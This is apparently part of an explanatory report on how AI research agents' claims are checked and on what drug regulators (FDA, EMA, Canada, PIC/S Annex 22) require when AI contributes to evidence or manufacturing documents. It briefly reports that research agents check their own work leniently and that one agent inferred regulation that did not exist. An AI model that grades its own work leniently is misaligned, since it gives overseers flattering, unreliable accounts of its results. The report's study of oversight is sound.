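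The two agents' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The first agent found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. On the same scale, the second found them 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out. A reviewer who compared the intervals would see a tiny possible effect that only one set of choices could detect, rather than the conflict suggested by comparing "significant" with "not significant".

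For compound 17, the company should therefore fix the rules for fitting curves and excluding wells before the second analyst starts. If the results then differ, the cause is more likely to be a mistake than a difference in judgment.

### Trying to break the claim

Fa and Culjak propose that every claim an agent draws from existing data should come with the agent's best attempt to refute it. Scientists have long known that they should test their claims this way, but each extra check took time away from the next paper. Agents can run analyses quickly, so they can also attempt refutations quickly. Under the proposal, journals would require a working package of code and data, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

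They cite a system called POPPER as evidence that this is feasible. POPPER designs a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail, runs them on existing databases and combines the results as *e-values*. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. One standard way to get an e-value from a p-value is

e = 1 / (2√p)

so a p-value of 0.04 gives 2.5 and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. The e-values from successive tests multiply. After these two tests the product is 12.5, and another p-value of 0.04 would raise it to about 31. If the hypothesis is false, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many tests the system runs. Ordinary p-values lose this protection when an analyst keeps testing until something works.

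Fa and Culjak report that POPPER matched PhD-level bioinformaticians at validating hypotheses and took a fraction of the time. But the 5% limit holds only if each test is relevant to the hypothesis. In one failure, an agent found a significant link between genetic variants and a gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and took this as evidence of regulation that didn't exist. Better statistics can't correct a badly chosen test, so choosing the tests is a good use of an expert's time.

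Lee and colleagues found that research agents often check their own work leniently, so a different agent should try to refute their claims. The reviewer should approve the list of tests before seeing any results.

POPPER has so far analysed only existing data, and no database contains the IC50 of compound 17 against the mutant. Fa and Culjak accept this limit and argue that agents' conclusions in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. A similar principle applies under M7, where a negative Ames test overrules any structural alert. The mutant and hERG assays could likewise overturn the recommendation for compound 17, and an expert who asked for them at the start might spare the company much of the 117 hours of checking.

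## What do drug regulators require when a model contributes to the evidence?

Drug regulators expect companies to document where their data came from, show that a model is reliable for the specific use, and have qualified people check its output. But none of the main documents on AI they have issued since 2025 requires a company to mark each statement as an observation or an inference. Most of these documents are drafts or principles without legal force. The firmest requirement comes from older manufacturing rules, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied to AI-written documents in April 2026.

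Since November 2026, the FDA has called AI "super intelligence" in its documents, following an executive order. The term refers to the same technology.

### Ten principles from Europe and the United States

In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA jointly published ten principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They apply to AI that generates or analyses evidence in nonclinical studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. The agencies describe the principles as a foundation for good practice, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

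The sixth principle comes closest to a rule on provenance. Under it, companies should document their data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions in enough detail for others to trace and verify them. For the invented compound 17, this record would show that a prediction program produced the IC50 of 90 nM against the mutant. But the principle doesn't cover how results are worded, so a company could put the record in an appendix and still write "IC50 of 90 nM" in the summary.

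The agencies also want every AI system to have a clear *context of use*, meaning the specific question the system helps answer and the role its output plays. For example, a potency predictor may be good enough to choose which compounds to test but not to replace the test.

Under the eighth principle, companies should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because users may accept its errors or reject its correct answers. The tenth principle calls for plain-language information on a system's performance, limitations and underlying data. This information could help a reader judge a prediction, but it describes the system as a whole and doesn't identify which statements are predictions.

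### What the FDA's draft guidance covers

The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), gives much more detail. It covers models that produce information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

The draft excludes drug discovery, so it wouldn't apply to a company that used the 90 nM prediction to decide whether to advance compound 17. It also excludes AI that only makes work more efficient, for example by drafting a submission, as long as its use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. These exclusions cover much of what companies now do with language models.

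The condition on drafting is hard to apply. If a model drops the word "predicted" while rewriting a toxicity summary, the summary misstates the study's results, even though the results themselves haven't changed. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure whether a use falls within the guidance.

The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA lists it as "Not for implementation". The US health department's database still listed it as a draft in July 2026, and there is no clear sign of a final version since. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departure of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had made the timing of its AI plans uncertain.

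### The seven steps applied to one question

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after dosing. The *sponsor*, the company responsible for the trial, now wants to use a model to decide which participants can go home after dosing.

Step 1 is to define the question. In this example, the question is which participants have a low enough risk to go home after dosing. Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and its prediction alone determines where the participant is monitored.

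Step 3 is to assess the model risk, which combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how serious the results of a wrong answer would be. The model risk for Drug A is high because both ratings are high. The decision is based only on the model, and a participant sent home by mistake might not get treatment in time.

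The FDA compares this with Drug B, an injectable drug for which a model uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer measures a sample from each batch as well. This lowers the model's influence, so the model risk is medium.

The FDA's examples stop at step 3, so the rest of the Drug A example is invented. Step 4 is to plan how to show that the model is credible for this use. The sponsor should describe the model, its training and its data, which should be accurate, complete and traceable. The FDA may ask for all of this for a high-risk model and very little for a low-risk one. The test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, so Drug A's sponsor chooses a separate trial in which 20 participants had the reaction.

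Step 5 is to carry out the plan. The model rates 19 of those 20 participants as high risk, so it catches 95% of the reactions. The FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate. Here the 95% interval runs from 76% to 99%, so the model could be missing almost a quarter of the people who would have the reaction.

The sponsor should also explain how it estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions. The FDA suggests that repeatability studies may help, but these can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

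In step 6, the sponsor should report the results and any departures from the plan, such as dropping participants with missing laboratory values.

Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate, and with only 20 reactions in the test it probably isn't. The sponsor could collect more data, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the model's use. It could also add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model.

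The sponsor could have a doctor review every low-risk rating. The FDA would then expect the sponsor to test the doctor and the model together. This is sensible because the review does little to reduce the model's influence if doctors accept most of its wrong ratings, as radiologists did in the mammogram experiment.

If a model stays in use, the sponsor should keep monitoring it and repeat some of the steps when it changes. Developers often update commercial language models, so a company that relies on one could have to retest it frequently.

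A sponsor that follows the seven steps makes the model's contribution visible, because it has to state in the context of use what the model predicts, then compare those predictions with observed data. This works well for one model that answers one question. But a language model that drafts a long report makes hundreds of statements of different kinds, and defining a context of use for each would be impractical.

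### A warning letter about AI-written specifications

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter sent on 2 April 2026 to a manufacturer of homeopathic drugs. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA found that the company had not reviewed these documents. This violated a regulation that requires a manufacturer's quality-control staff to approve or reject specifications and procedures.

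Purolea had also distributed drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When inspectors raised this, the company replied that its AI agent had never told it about the requirement. Checking each AI-written document for mistakes might not have revealed the problem, because a reviewer must know the rules independently of the AI to notice that one is missing.

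If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA did not forbid the company from using AI.

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter as the first in which the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations. Earlier warning letters that mentioned AI concerned whether AI products were medical devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

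The case doesn't show how much review is enough, because Purolea's failings were extreme. Inspectors found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. A well-run manufacturer whose staff read an AI-written procedure too quickly would be harder to judge.

*Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that a submission relying on AI-generated data without independent human validation may not meet the FDA's existing standards for data integrity. A prediction from any program also should not count as raw data under the US laboratory rules for safety studies.

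### Canada's guidance on real-world evidence

Canada's Drug Agency advises public drug plans on which treatments to pay for, but doesn't license drugs. Its 2026 guidance concerns real-world evidence, which comes from sources such as medical records and disease registries. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the guidance focuses on AI that extracts structured data from free text and images.

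Companies should disclose that they used AI, justify choosing it over established methods, and describe how people were involved. For a language model, they should report details such as its version, settings and prompting strategy. They should also describe the reviewers' qualifications and how they resolve disagreements between reviewers.

The agency also wants to know how the system handles negation and time in clinical notes. If a note reads "no chest pain since March", a model could wrongly record current chest pain, an observation nobody made, or record only "no chest pain" and omit what the note suggests, that the patient had it earlier.

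The agency treats causal inference, such as concluding from medical records that a drug prevented heart attacks, as a higher-risk use. It expects companies to vary their assumptions, compare the result with those from other methods and check it against clinical evidence. The Canadian guidance comes closest to separating observations from inferences because it sets these extra checks for some conclusions, but it doesn't require companies to label every inference.

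### Europe's draft ban on language models in critical manufacturing

The most restrictive text is *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an organisation through which medicines inspectorates cooperate. It is a draft annex to the European Union's manufacturing guidelines and covers models that don't change during use and always return the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning good manufacturing practice applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other manufacturing work, qualified staff should be responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

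Purolea used a language model to write specifications, which would probably count as a critical use because specifications define an acceptable product. If so, the draft would prohibit it even if an expert checked every line, whereas the FDA would allow it with review.

Requiring identical outputs is a weak safeguard against errors. A company may be able to make a language model give the same answer every time, but that answer can still be wrong, and a model whose wording varies slightly may be more accurate.

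For the models it permits, the draft is more specific about uncertainty than the FDA's guidance. It says the system should, where applicable, log a confidence score for every prediction during testing, and the company should consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. The model also has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to know how well people do the job now.

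Even if regulators lift the ban, language models would have trouble meeting some of the draft's other requirements. The test data should be independent of the training data, but a company usually can't find out whether a commercial model was trained on the company's test questions. Confidence scores would also be a problem, because the models' stated uncertainties ranked their errors on molecules poorly.

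The ban may not survive. Responses to the draft suggested support for allowing generative AI, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop on the subject in June and July. EMA asked experts there whether guardrails, meaning controls that prevent or detect bad outputs, can reliably stop hallucinations and fabricated data, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and human oversight. In February 2026, EMA (2026) reported that the draft had received about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected a final text by the end of the year. On 4 November, the annex was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

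### Disclosing AI is different from labelling inference

The documents differ in what they ask companies to identify.

| Document | Status | What the company should identify |
|---|---|---|
| EMA–FDA principles | Not binding | Data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions |
| FDA draft guidance | Draft, not binding | The model's role in answering a question and the uncertainty of its output |
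| US manufacturing regulation applied to Purolea | Binding | Nothing specific to AI, but the quality unit must approve specifications and procedures |
| Canadian guidance | Issued for reimbursement submissions | Whether and how the company used AI, and how people were involved |
| Draft Annex 22 | Draft | A confidence score for each prediction and the features behind it, where applicable |

A statement that a company used AI wouldn't show a reader which claims are inferences. "Prepared with AI assistance" would apply equally to the measured and the predicted potency in the compound 17 summary. Each inferred claim has to be labeled as an inference, and the label should stay if a person rewrites the sentence. This problem doesn't arise in one narrow area, covered by the ICH M7 guideline on impurities, where the company openly submits predictions in place of a test.

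European regulators haven't yet settled even the simpler question of what drug companies must disclose about AI-generated content in submissions. When companies asked at the February meeting, the regulators said they had no position yet and warned that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. As of June, EMA aimed to complete its guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027. Another meeting with industry in October introduced no new binding requirements, according to ICT&health's *Zoektocht naar Europese regels voor AI in geneesmiddelenonderzoek*.

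### Should review shrink as a tool proves reliable?

In May 2026, Michael Davis, then acting director of the FDA's drug centre, repeated the position set out in the Purolea letter. He added that the reviewer must be an expert and must clear any AI output before anyone acts on it. But neither Davis nor the letter specified how thorough the review must be.

In National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green suggests that a standard that lets companies review a tool less as they validate its reliability could encourage innovation. Without clear rules, quality staff have little reason to review less, because regulators could hold them responsible for what they miss.

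The idea has some support in the regulators' documents. In both the FDA's draft guidance and the joint principles, the amount of oversight depends on the model's risk. Under the draft Annex 22, a company may test a model less if people review its output, but the company then has to monitor the reviewers' performance and keep records. For a critical process or a lightly tested model, the company may have to check every output.

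There is also an arithmetic case for some reduction in review. Suppose one tool is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors. Then 2% of the final outputs are wrong. A tool that is wrong only 0.5% of the time would produce fewer wrong outputs even without review. But the company would first have to demonstrate that error rate, and it would need about 600 correct outputs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

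The result would also hold only for similar inputs. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, advised a company that used AI to rate manufacturing problems by risk. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings, they found that the model had never rated a problem at one site as high risk, although some should have been. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", but the site with no high ratings did packaging.

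Checking every output didn't catch that error. A good record at the sterile site would also have been a poor reason to reduce review at the packaging site. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

A company can reasonably review fewer outputs when the task is narrow and repeated, such as copying IC50 values from a database. It should still check a random sample, look for patterns across many outputs, and return to full review when the model or the inputs change. Reducing review is much harder to justify for interpretations. A company is unlikely to have 600 past recommendations that are comparable to the one on compound 17 and have known outcomes, so an expert should still review each new recommendation.
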